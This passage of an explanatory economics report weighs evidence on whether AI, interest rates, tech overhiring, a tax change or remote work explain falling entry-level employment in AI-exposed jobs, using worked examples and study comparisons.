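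The break also came so soon after ChatGPT's release that, if AI caused it, employers must have been acting mainly on expectations about AI, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest adopters did. Technology firms had already begun to cut back before ChatGPT came out, as Hill (2026) points out in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, and Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment to interest rates.

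### Why the hiring rate recovered when the jobs did not

By early 2025 the hiring rate of young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered, though not necessarily because employers were hiring more. The Census Bureau calculates the rate by dividing hires by the average number of people employed during the quarter, so it can also rise when employment shrinks.

In a hypothetical industry with 1,000 young workers, a fifth of the young workers leave or turn 25 each quarter, and employers hire 200 more. Employers then cut hiring to 160 a quarter and keep it there.

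| | Before the cut | First quarter after it | Ninth quarter after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 834 |
| Hires | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Leavers | 200 | 200 | 167 |
| Young workers at the end | 1,000 | 960 | 827 |
| Hiring rate | 20% | 16.3% | 19.3% |

After nine quarters the hiring rate is almost back to normal, but there are still 40 fewer openings a quarter, and 17% of the young workers' jobs are gone. For a graduate looking for work, the number of openings, now 160 a quarter, matters much more than the hiring rate.

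Meng and Chen rebuilt Tucker's measures for the year to early 2025 and compared industries exposed to AI with others. Relative to other industries, the number of young people hired in exposed industries was 18% lower than before ChatGPT, while the hiring rate was only 6% lower. Separations were down by about 15%, but the separation rate had hardly changed. Fewer young people were leaving mainly because these industries employed fewer of them.

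### Graduates sorted by what they studied

The public tables don't identify graduates, so they can't show directly how graduates have fared. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, links individual graduation records to employment and earnings records. It scores each college major by the jobs its graduates used to enter, then compares successive graduating classes. It follows graduates into any job they take, so someone who trained as a programmer but works in a café is still included.

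Graduates of the most exposed tenth of majors became five percentage points less likely to have any work in the quarter after graduation, relative to graduates of less exposed majors. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, comparable to the loss from graduating into a large recession. About half of this drop came from lower pay within the sectors that hire these graduates, and the rest came from a shift into worse-paid sectors, such as restaurants and shops.

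This helps explain why starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure in the payroll records. A software company may pay its few new programmers as well as ever while the graduates it turned away earn much less elsewhere, and a study of pay within occupations would not show that loss.

The effects shrink in the years after graduation, partly because some graduates move to better jobs, but remain substantial for the most exposed majors. Such losses can last. *Did Timing Matter?* (2019), a U.S. Census Bureau working paper on the ten years after the Great Recession began, found that the youngest workers lost up to 13% of their earnings. One reason was that they remained less likely to work for high-paying employers, even after finding work again.

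This evidence most closely matches what graduates fear, and it is harder to dismiss than the evidence from occupations or industries. But as Hill notes, earnings in the most exposed majors had begun to weaken before ChatGPT's release, and the study, like others, can't show how much of the later decline is due to AI.

### Young and older workers in the same industries

Meng and Chen calculated a triple difference from the Quarterly Workforce Indicators to see whether workers aged 22 to 24 did worse than those aged 35 to 44 in the same industries. They defined exposed industries as the top fifth by AI exposure.

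With each term standing for a change in log employment, the formula is

triple difference = (young exposed − young other) − (older exposed − older other).

Meng and Chen measured the changes from the year before ChatGPT to the last quarter of 2025, in the 21 states whose records go back far enough for a comparison with 2001:

(−0.143 − 0.082) − (0.023 − 0.069) = −0.225 − (−0.047) = −0.178.

The second bracket is −0.047 because Meng and Chen subtracted before rounding. In percentages, young workers' employment fell by about 13% in exposed industries and rose by about 9% in others. Older workers' employment grew by 2% in exposed industries and 7% in others. Exposed industries were therefore a little weak for both age groups, and subtracting the older workers' gap removes that shared weakness. The result, −0.178, is a relative fall of about 16% in young workers' employment, with a 95% interval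 from roughly 8% to 24%.

The loss is heavily concentrated among the youngest. For people aged 25 to 34, the same calculation gives a fall of only about 3%, which could be due to chance.

### A weaker result from the household survey

Meng and Chen repeated the analysis with the monthly Current Population Survey, which records people's occupations, and compared 22- to 25-year-olds with people aged 30 to 49. Up to June 2025 the estimate was close to zero (−0.018, or a fall of about 2%), but the survey has so few young respondents that they could easily have missed a fall of less than about 11%. From July 2025 to September 2026 the estimate was −0.127, or a fall of about 12%.

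The fall is relative, as the number of young people in exposed occupations was almost the same as in 2022. The gap opened because young people's employment grew in less exposed occupations, and older workers' employment grew faster in exposed occupations than in others.

The −0.127 estimate comes from adding up all workers in the country before comparing the groups, so large occupations count for more than small ones. Meng and Chen also ran a version that gives every combination of occupation, state and month the same weight, so programmers in California count no more than court reporters in Vermont. This version's estimate is smaller, at −0.020, and can't be distinguished from zero.

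The decline may be concentrated in a few large occupations, in which case the first weighting is the better guide to how many young people it affects. The two methods may also differ because the second uses only cells in which the survey finds at least one worker, since zero has no logarithm. If the only young court reporter in a state's sample loses her job, the cell drops out and her loss is not counted. This should matter much less in the far larger employer records, where the two methods nearly agree, at −0.156 and −0.162 nationally. The household survey therefore adds only weak support to what the employer records show.

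### Fewer hires or more departures

Tucker attributes the fall in employment among young people mainly to reduced hiring. The same records can make it look like the result of people leaving their jobs, depending on how one counts those who start and leave within a single quarter.

A hypothetical company has 100 young workers. In a normal quarter it hires 20 people, who all stay, and 20 of its existing staff leave. A year later it again hires 20 people and loses 20 existing staff, but six of the new hires are also gone by the end of the quarter.

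| | Normal quarter | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| All hires | 20 | 20 |
| All separations | 20 | 26 |
| Hires still there at the end of the quarter | 20 | 14 |
| Separations of people there at the start | 20 | 20 |
| Net change in staff | 0 | −6 |

The company has six fewer workers whether or not you count the six people who were hired and then left. If you count them, the whole loss comes from six extra departures, but if you leave them out, it comes from six fewer hires.

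The same thing happens in the real data. Meng and Chen find that hires and separations together contributed −0.237 to the triple difference. People ageing from one band to another and small differences in definitions added back 0.059, bringing the total to −0.178.

| Contribution since ChatGPT | Counting everyone | Leaving out people who start and leave within a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | −0.046 | −0.148 |
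| Separations | −0.191 | −0.089 |
| Total | −0.237 | −0.237 |

Separations account for about 80% of the loss when everyone is counted, but hires account for over 60% of it when very short jobs are excluded. The U.S. Census Bureau recommends excluding these jobs because they add noise, and Tucker's measures exclude them. This is sensible for graduates, since few of them are looking for jobs that last only a few weeks. But the end of the quarter is an arbitrary cutoff. Someone who works from 20 March to 10 April counts as employed at the end of March, while someone who works from 5 January to 25 March does not, although the second job lasted almost four times as long.

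Household surveys also point to weaker hiring rather than layoffs. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that fewer young people were entering exposed occupations from unemployment or from outside the workforce, and that those already in them were no more likely to leave. The result for entrants is significant only at the 10% level. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Dallas Fed, in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, similarly found that fewer people were moving straight into work from outside the workforce and that layoffs played no important role. Meng and Chen also checked entry and found a change of +1%, but the margin of error runs from −28% to +31%, so this is weak evidence either way.

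Any general slowdown hits young workers hardest, so a fall in their hiring doesn't necessarily mean that employers have turned against beginners. In Meng and Chen's figures, hiring rates fell for both young and older workers, in exposed industries and in others. In exposed industries, the rate fell proportionally less for young workers than for older ones, though it was calculated on a shrinking base, which makes it look stronger. The employer records are therefore compatible with a general hiring slowdown in exposed industries. Studies inside firms can better detect a specific shift away from juniors, and Raymond and Dillon found one among programmers.

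Meng and Chen also looked at unions, since employers that find it hard to dismiss people might cut hiring instead. The triple difference was −0.227 where union membership was above the median and −0.163 where it was below. But it was almost the same in states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions, so this is only weak evidence that unions matter.

### The same gap after 2001 and 2008–09

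Meng and Chen then repeated the calculation for the two earlier recessions and their aftermath, using the same list of exposed industries. The table shows changes in log employment.

| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
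| Ages 35–44, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The recent figure lies between the two earlier ones, and the differences are well within the margin of error. Young people have therefore lost about as much ground in these industries twice before, when language models could not have been the cause. Those earlier gaps were still present about three years after each recession began, so the length of the recent decline is not strong evidence that AI caused it either.

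Other workers have fared better since 2022 than they did in the two earlier periods. In both of those, older workers' employment fell by about 7% in exposed industries and by a similar amount or more in other industries. This time it rose by 2% in exposed industries, though a rise that small could be chance. Young people in other industries also did well. A recession explains the earlier gaps, but since 2022 young people in exposed industries have fallen behind while other workers' employment has grown.

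Meng and Chen calculated the triple difference for 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession. The middle 95% of results ran from −0.084 to +0.083, so a triple difference of −0.178 is far outside the normal range. But the windows overlap heavily, so they cover only a few separate periods. Meng and Chen also designed this test after seeing their main results.

The recurrence therefore weakens one argument for AI as the cause. An ordinary slump in the exposed industries also opens a gap between young and older workers there, so such a gap isn't enough to show that AI is responsible, even though AI is expected to replace beginners first. AI may still have caused the recent gap. Hiring in these industries has fallen this time without a recession, and AI is one possible cause, alongside interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

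The 2001 recession may be the more useful comparison because it followed the collapse of the dot-com boom. With very short jobs excluded, hires contributed −0.143 to the gap after 2001 and separations −0.087, almost the same as in the recent period. After 2008, separations contributed far more than hires. The recent decline therefore looks more like the end of a technology boom than like a financial crisis, which makes the cutbacks at technology firms since 2022 a serious alternative to AI as an explanation.

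Meng and Chen also reassigned the "exposed" label to industries at random 999 times and checked how often chance produced a gap as large as the real one. This almost never happened when any industry could receive the label, but it happened about 12% of the time when they shuffled labels only within broad sectors. Much of the gap may therefore be common to whole sectors, such as finance or information, rather than specific to the industries within them that AI can affect most. Tucker's finding that exposure matters within most sectors is evidence against this. Neither result is decisive, since a real but modest effect might also produce a figure of 12% in data from 21 states.

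If the cause is a temporary slump, young people should start to catch up. In a typical period between recessions, they gained about 6% on older workers in exposed industries. At the end of 2025, they were still falling behind nationally. The triple difference averaged −0.076 from the start of 2023 to mid-2025 and −0.156 in the second half of 2025.

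## The argument that interest rates and timing explain the decline

If young workers' losses come from a slump, the most obvious cause is expensive credit. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 to bring down inflation. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that higher rates explain the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does, mainly because employers began to cut back before ChatGPT was released. The evidence largely supports them on the timing. But their argument also requires higher rates to have hurt jobs exposed to AI more than other jobs, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

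### Job advertisements fell from spring 2022

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet are economists at Google, which sells AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the findings. They analysed 238 million US job advertisements that Lightcast collected between September 2019 and August 2025, and ranked occupations by the same AI exposure ratings as the payroll study. Advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, and fell sharply during the rest of the year, although ChatGPT was not released until November.

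Iscenko and Curto Millet note that almost half of the employment decline among young software developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. AI would have had to spread remarkably fast to cause this early decline. OpenAI began letting other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software only in March 2023, and it didn't sell a version with security guarantees for large firms until August. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of businesses with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they were using AI to produce goods or services.

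Firms could have cut hiring in anticipation of AI, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, but that can't explain a fall that began in spring 2022. There is also some evidence that learning about AI doesn't change hiring plans. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do came to think it could automate more office work than they had assumed, but didn't plan to hire fewer people. They may act differently when a post falls vacant.

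Expensive credit can hurt beginners in particular because hiring one is an investment. Suppose training a new analyst costs a firm $30,000 up front, and for the next four years she brings in $8,000 a year more than her pay, or $32,000 in total. At an interest rate of 1%, that future income is worth about $31,200 today, so hiring her is profitable. At 6% it is worth only about $27,700, and the firm would do better to leave the post empty or hire someone who needs no training.

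Interest rates also affect the hiring of trainees in jobs less exposed to AI, such as welding. They can explain why young people lost ground in exposed jobs and not in others only if exposed jobs are more sensitive to rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that they are, because 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in information, finance or professional services, which they consider the sectors most sensitive to the cost of capital. In the least exposed fifth, the share is less than 2%.

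They also point out that advertisements for exposed jobs fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. This suggests that employers in these fields stop recruiting quickly when they are nervous. But young people's employment held up better in exposed jobs than in other jobs that year, according to the payroll records, so a steep fall in advertisements does not always lead to a loss of employment.

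Finally, Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that downturns hit newcomers first. They cite LinkedIn figures from July 2025 that put entry-level hiring 23% below its pre-pandemic level and all hiring 18% below. Most of the fall therefore affected workers at all levels. Unemployment rose later. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, the rate for people aged 20 to 24 was at a 54-year low of 5.5% in spring 2023, a year after job advertisements had peaked, and reached 8.2% in December 2025.

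### Unemployment claims and graduating classes

Frank and colleagues used official unemployment records to find when the trouble in jobs exposed to AI began. The lead author is affiliated with Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which helped fund the work. For each state and month from January 2015 to October 2025, they counted the people claiming unemployment benefit by last occupation and divided each count by employment in that occupation. The records distinguish only 22 broad occupational groups, from construction, the least exposed, to computing and mathematics, the most exposed.

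The risk of being on unemployment benefit is usually 20% to 80% lower in occupations exposed to AI. From early 2022 this advantage shrank, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it disappeared. In the most exposed occupations the risk began to rise months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off soon afterwards. If AI had been the main cause, the risk should have kept rising as more firms adopted it.

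They also tested whether interest rates could account for the change. When they left rates out of the calculation, occupations exposed to AI appeared to do much worse after ChatGPT's release. When they allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the Federal Reserve's rate, the ChatGPT effect became statistically insignificant and added almost nothing to the model's fit.

Interest rates climbed from near zero in 2022 and then stayed high, so the data for these years mostly show a single lasting change that began a few months before ChatGPT's release. Anything else that changed in 2022 and lasted, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, would fit the decline about as well, which makes the timing less decisive evidence for interest rates than it seems.

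Unemployment claims are also a poor guide to what graduates fear. A person normally has to have lost a job to claim, so a graduate whom nobody has hired usually can't. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and AI could close a large share of entry-level posts without much effect on claims. The national pattern also doesn't hold in a few states, including California and Washington, where many technology companies are based. Unemployment risk in computing jobs did rise there after ChatGPT's release, and Frank and colleagues accept that timing can't rule out AI as a cause in those states.

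They therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to see which first jobs each graduating class obtained. They compared a class's share of the first jobs in highly exposed occupations with its share of all first jobs. If the class of 2022 took 20% of all first jobs but only 18% of the highly exposed ones, its shortfall would be

(18 − 20) ÷ 20 = −10%.

The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed almost identical paths in their first two years. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse at getting the jobs most exposed to AI, but this gap appeared before ChatGPT came out and changed little when it was released. These classes also did worse at getting well-paid jobs, and that pattern was, if anything, clearer. They may have graduated into a general shortage of good jobs, with exposure to AI playing little part.

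When Frank and colleagues counted only first jobs that began within a year of graduation, the class of 2023 found AI-exposed jobs faster than other jobs, as earlier classes had. Without that limit, graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than their classmates, which at first seemed to implicate AI. However, the records ended in December 2024, so these classes had been observed for less time than earlier ones.

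The researchers also matched graduates to three million course syllabuses and scored how closely each programme's content resembled work that AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of more exposed programmes found their first jobs a little faster and earned a little more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had made their skills worthless. But the differences are tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations in search time and less than 0.01 in pay, and the analysis leaves out anyone who found no job within three years. In the same data, the extra pay associated with a more exposed first job shrank by about 70% after ChatGPT. This is evidence in the other direction, though the pay figures are estimates from a model.

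What has happened so far is probably not a good reason for students to give up writing or programming, but the syllabus results are weak evidence that AI has not affected graduates' prospects.

### Junior and senior advertisements

If AI replaces beginners first, advertisements for junior jobs should have fallen more than those for senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, both fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and junior advertisements stabilised sooner.

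*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports a similar result. The bank's researchers also used Lightcast data, but they ranked occupations by Anthropic's measure of observed AI use. Advertisements for exposed occupations had begun to fall behind others before 2022. There was no clear further break after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stabilised after 2023. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior jobs showed no clear trend relative to those for senior jobs. The researchers concluded that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but is not its main driver. The New York Fed doesn't sell AI, so its researchers' similar finding makes the commercial interest of Google's economists less of a worry.

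Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that when job advertisements for junior and senior workers fall in parallel, employment can still fall far more among the young, because existing staff age into the older groups while only new hires can refill the youngest. Employers in fields exposed to AI could therefore have produced the age pattern in the payroll records by cutting hiring at all levels, without singling out beginners.

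One study of job advertisements does find that demand for beginners fell relative to demand for experienced workers, at least among programmers. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) compared advertisements for software developers from before and after ChatGPT's release. They classed those asking for up to three years' experience as junior and the rest as senior. Junior advertisements fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones, and by 11–13% relative to junior advertisements for other computing and mathematical jobs. Advertisements for mechanical engineers, who need similar qualifications but do more physical work, showed no break.

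The three studies disagree even though all of them used Lightcast data. Westby and colleagues looked only at software, while the other two studies pooled all exposed occupations. Westby and colleagues also measured the years of experience that employers asked for, whereas the other two used Lightcast's own labels, which come from job titles and descriptions. Employers mostly kept the same titles and raised their requirements. The average experience they asked for rose from 5.30 to 5.64 years within a year, and almost none of the rise came from a change in the mix of titles. Labels that rely heavily on titles could miss this increase.

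The 14–15% also does not mean that one in seven junior jobs disappeared. Suppose there are 100 junior and 100 senior advertisements, and employers raise the experience required in seven of the junior ones from three years to four, which makes them senior. There are now 93 junior and 107 senior advertisements, so the ratio of junior to senior has fallen by 13%. No jobs have disappeared, but a graduate without experience would not qualify for those seven.

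It is also uncertain whether AI was the reason. Earlier research that Westby and colleagues cite found that employers raise their requirements whenever the labour market is weak, and in 2023 many experienced programmers were looking for work. A firm that can hire someone with five years' experience for the same money has little reason to train a beginner. The comparison with other computing jobs accounts for this effect only to the extent that those jobs shared it. Westby and colleagues also mention that advertisements for junior software jobs began to fall relative to senior ones across all industries in mid-2022, a few months too early for ChatGPT to have been the cause.

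### How sensitive exposed jobs are to interest rates

Both sides of the dispute rely on a 2020 study by Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner, which estimated how interest rates affect employment in different occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard. But the study predates ChatGPT, so the tasks it counted as easy to automate are not necessarily those a language model can do.

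Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the study's estimates of interest-rate sensitivity with AI exposure. On average, the more exposed occupations were less sensitive to interest rates. Building work, for example, depends heavily on the cost of borrowing, but a language model can do very little of it. When they split occupations into a more sensitive half and a less sensitive half, young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse than average in both.

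Brynjolfsson and colleagues then controlled for interest-rate sensitivity in their main comparison of occupations. The difference in young workers' employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI fell only from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. In the larger set of firms with records since 2021, it fell from 19.3 points to 17.4.

These numbers are not conclusive because the sensitivity measure has serious weaknesses for this purpose. Zens and colleagues estimated it from rate changes before 2020, and it mostly reflects how rates affect the production of goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture well how the 2022 rises affected office work. It is also less detailed than the exposure ratings and does not account for age. A software company that depends on investors' money may be very sensitive to interest rates in a way that this measure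 misses.

Meng and Chen ran into a similar problem with public data. Their measure of rate sensitivity predicted employment poorly and in the wrong direction, so they could not rule out interest rates. When they dropped the fifth of occupations that respond most to the business cycle, the relative fall in young people's employment in the household survey shrank from about 12% to about 9% and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the fall may therefore be cyclical, though the survey is too small to show how much.

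The most useful estimate comes from Tucker, who used the government employer records to measure how industries respond to unexpected changes in interest rates. Employment, hiring and separations were not especially sensitive to these changes in industries with high exposure to AI. He calculated that rate surprises up to 2023 could explain at most a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025. If the whole 12% fall counts as relative, a quarter is about 3 points. He found no evidence that rate surprises could explain why hiring dropped so quickly in the most exposed industries.

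Comparisons within a single firm also remove the effect of interest rates, since expensive credit affects the whole company. The method fails only if the firm responds by cutting its young office staff first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded in February 2026 that the decline in these comparisons becomes significant only in 2024.

Conceding the timing objection also removes much of its force. Iscenko and Curto Millet are probably right that AI could not have caused much of the decline by June 2023. But by 2024 companies had had time to buy AI tools and reorganise some work around them, and interest rates had stopped rising. The size of the later decline is uncertain, because the within-firm estimate for the most exposed jobs shrank by more than half when the researchers revised their data in 2026.

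### Why the gap could widen after rates peaked

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also reply that the gap between AI-exposed and other jobs kept widening until June 2026, although interest rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell. This is weaker evidence against the interest-rate explanation than it looks, because the number of young workers can keep falling for years after a single cut in hiring.

Take an invented bank that employs 400 people aged 22 to 25 and hires a hundred 22-year-olds each year. In 2023 it reduces its intake to 80 and keeps it there. If nobody leaves, its young workforce falls as follows:

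| | Hired that year | Employees aged 22–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 400 |
| 2023 | 80 | 380 |
| 2024 | 80 | 360 |
| 2025 | 80 | 340 |
| 2026 | 80 | 320 |

The bank's hiring fell only once, in 2023, but its employment fell that year and in each of the next three. This could explain why the New York Fed found that the gap in advertisements stabilised after 2023, while the gap in employment in the payroll records kept growing. Real firms adjust faster than this bank, because young people also quit and some join at 24 or 25. Still, a shock in 2022 and 2023 could plausibly have kept the employment gap growing for much of the period that the payroll records cover.

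The lag can't explain continued weak hiring in exposed jobs for much longer. If expensive credit was the main cause, cheaper credit should revive that hiring, and the employment gap should stop growing by about 2027 and then begin to close. The gap in job advertisements had stabilised by 2025, but the New York Fed's researchers report no recovery.

### Sweden

Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. That gap makes it no easier to separate the effects of interest rates and AI than the eight-month gap in the United States. But Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues studied monthly tax records that list everyone on every Swedish employer's payroll, along with 4.6 million job advertisements. With the payroll records, researchers can see exactly who joins and leaves each employer.

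Job advertisements support the interest-rate explanation. They began to fall in April 2022 in occupations at every level of exposure to AI. Advertisements for highly exposed occupations fell by about 12% more than others after the rate rise, and any further fall after ChatGPT's release was too small to distinguish from zero.

However, Lodefalk and colleagues found that an occupation's exposure to AI was unrelated to its sensitivity to interest rates. If so, it is odd that exposed occupations lost so many more advertisements just after rates rose. Either the sensitivity measure is poor, or something else, perhaps the end of the pandemic hiring boom, reduced demand for workers in exposed jobs at about the same time.

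Within individual employers, however, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations by the first half of 2025. Workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected. Almost all of the adjustment came from hiring fewer young people, and the change in separations was only about a quarter as large. Swedish law limits employers' choice of whom to dismiss, generally requiring them to dismiss the newest staff first, so a firm that wants fewer juniors may find it easier not to hire them.

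A rate rise doesn't easily explain this. It could make an employer wary of all trainees, but there is no obvious reason it would make a company warier of its young payroll clerks than of its young warehouse staff. The 5.5% is also close to the latest American within-firm estimate for the most exposed jobs, about 5%. Both estimates are much smaller than the 19% gap across all firms in the American payroll records. They may be a better guide to what AI has done, though they miss any effect AI has on whole companies.

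Researchers in Finland used similar records and methods and found no decline comparable to Sweden's. Lodefalk and colleagues adjusted their Swedish sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations, and their estimate barely changed. They don't know why the two countries differ. Finnish employers may have adopted AI less intensively, or vocational training may steer young Finns into jobs less exposed to AI.

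### Overhiring and a change in tax law

Many American technology companies had another reason to cut back in 2022. They had recruited heavily during the pandemic, as people worked, shopped and entertained themselves online. Advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply, which is consistent with firms finding that they had hired too many people.

The other reason was a tax rule, Section 174 of the US tax code. Until 2022, a company could deduct its research spending, including software developers' salaries, from its taxable income in the same year. From the 2022 tax year, it had to spread the deduction for work done in the United States over five years. Suppose a start-up earned $1 million and spent it all on US developers. Under the old rule it owed no tax, because it had made no profit. Under the new rule it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year,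 so it owed tax on at least $800,000. At the federal rate of 21%, that is a bill of at least $168,000, money that might otherwise have paid for a junior developer.

Frank and colleagues list overhiring and the tax change as possible causes of the decline, but they can't use their data to separate the effects of the two from each other or from the effect of interest rates. They know of no peer-reviewed estimate of how the tax change affected employment.

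Higher interest rates and the tax change should have affected technology firms and programmers most, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis without them. The estimate for young workers hardly changed when they excluded all computer occupations, and became only slightly smaller when they excluded firms in information and computer systems design. This is good evidence that the gap is not just the result of a technology slump. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but the gap kept growing over the following year. This weakens the tax explanation, though hiring may take time to respond.

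The checks are less conclusive about overhiring, because banks, retailers and consultancies may also have taken on too many people in 2021. Cuts at technology firms can also affect other jobs when programmers who can't find work there apply elsewhere.

An analysis that leaves out programmers also can't explain what happened to them, and they are among the graduates most worried about AI. The best available estimate is still Raymond and Dillon's, which attributes between 10% and 50% of the fall in technical hiring at the companies they studied to Copilot. Interest rates, overhiring and the tax change are plausible causes of the rest.

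## The argument that remote work explains the decline

More than two years before ChatGPT, remote work spread through many of the office jobs that language models do best. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a Forked Lightning article, the economist David Deming reports that Americans worked from home on 5% of workdays in 2019, more than 60% during the pandemic and still 25% in May 2026. If beginners are harder to train from a distance, employers may have turned to experienced staff, and studies that sort jobs by AI exposure would wrongly attribute the decline to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that this has happened. They have fairly good evidence that remote work hurts beginners, but weaker evidence that AI doesn't.

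### Why distance makes beginners expensive

A new analyst in an office can overhear how a colleague handles an angry client and ask a question across the desk. At home she has to arrange a call, so she asks less often, and her manager notices her mistakes later. Each thing she learns takes more of other people's time, and she takes longer to become useful.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), a New York Fed blog post by Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, describes how this worked at a Fortune 500 company. Employees who sat beside their colleagues received more feedback and mentoring, and younger employees lost the most when they were apart from their colleagues. Deming adds that the employees were software engineers, and that working in a different building from colleagues on the same campus reduced feedback as much as working over Zoom. Senior engineers wrote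 more code when working from home because they spent less time helping juniors.

The company also hired fewer inexperienced people and more experienced ones while its offices were closed. After the offices reopened, it went back to hiring younger workers, except for teams spread across several locations. A general slump would probably have affected both kinds of team, so this is good evidence that distance itself makes employers less willing to hire beginners, though it comes from only one company.

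Lambert and Schindler put the idea into a model with two key quantities: how much senior time each junior uses, and how quickly juniors become seniors. In the model, a junior's value to the firm is

The value of a junior hire to an employer is (output − pay − cost of senior time + chance of promotion × value of a senior) ÷ (interest rate + chance of leaving + chance of promotion).

Take an invented firm to which a senior is worth $120,000, after pay, over her whole time there. A junior produces $72,000 a year, earns $50,000 and uses a tenth of a senior's time, which costs $12,000. Each year she has a 25% chance of promotion and a 20% chance of leaving, and the interest rate is 5%. Her value in thousands of dollars is

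(72 − 50 − 12 + 0.25 × 120) ÷ 0.5 = 80.

If both kinds of worker are equally hard to recruit, the firm hires each in proportion to its value, so juniors make up 80 ÷ (80 + 120), or 40%, of its hires. The table shows what happens if remote work raises the cost of senior time to $18,000, lowers the chance of promotion to 20%, or does both.

| | Value of a junior | Junior share of hires |
|---|---|---|
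| Before remote work | $80,000 | 40% |
| More senior time | $68,000 | 36% |
| Slower promotion | $75,600 | 39% |
| Both | $62,200 | 34% |

Slower promotion lowers the junior share only if a senior is worth more to the firm than a junior. AI could also lower it by making a junior's output less valuable, so a lower junior share doesn't show whether slower promotion or AI is responsible.

### Two causes in the same jobs

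To separate them, Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires from online profiles and 407 million job advertisements, covering the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Like Hosseini and Lichtinger, they counted hires as junior if they were in the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority levels. They counted advertised jobs as junior if they asked for no more than three years' experience. By 2025 the junior share of hires had fallen roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

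The measure of AI exposure is the 2023 ratings, and the measure of remote-work exposure is the share of an occupation's job advertisements in 2021–22 that offered at least one day of remote work. The two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and cleaners are near the bottom.

A hypothetical economy with 100 occupations illustrates the problem. Forty-five are exposed to both AI and remote work, 45 to neither, five only to AI and five only to remote work. Suppose remote work lowers the junior share by 5 percentage points and AI has no effect. Of the 50 occupations exposed to AI, 45 lose 5 points, an average loss of 4.5 across the group. Of the other 50, only five lose 5 points, an average loss of 0.5. A researcher who looks only at AI will therefore find that it lowers the junior share by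 4 points, although its true effect is zero. The researcher can detect the mistake only from the ten occupations exposed to just one of the two causes, so the correction depends heavily on those ten being typical.

When Lambert and Schindler looked at each exposure separately, a rise of two standard deviations in either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025, and about 3 points in the share of advertisements open to juniors. Construction carpenters and financial analysts differ by roughly two standard deviations in exposure to remote work. Lambert and Schindler then put both exposures into the same regression. The table shows the average effect on the junior share of hires in 2023–25, in percentage points per standard deviation.

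| | Remote work | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing occupations, each cause separately | −1.69 | −1.34 |
| Comparing occupations, both together | −1.42 | −0.41 |
| Comparing firms, each cause separately | −1.88 | −1.59 |
| Comparing firms, both together | −1.57 | −0.45 |

Most of remote work's effect remains, while AI's effect shrinks by about 70% and is no longer statistically significant. In the advertisements, AI's effect disappears completely. The hiring results are less conclusive about AI because the 95% interval around the estimate of −0.41 runs from about −1.1 to +0.3, which includes an effect almost as large as the one AI seemed to have by itself.

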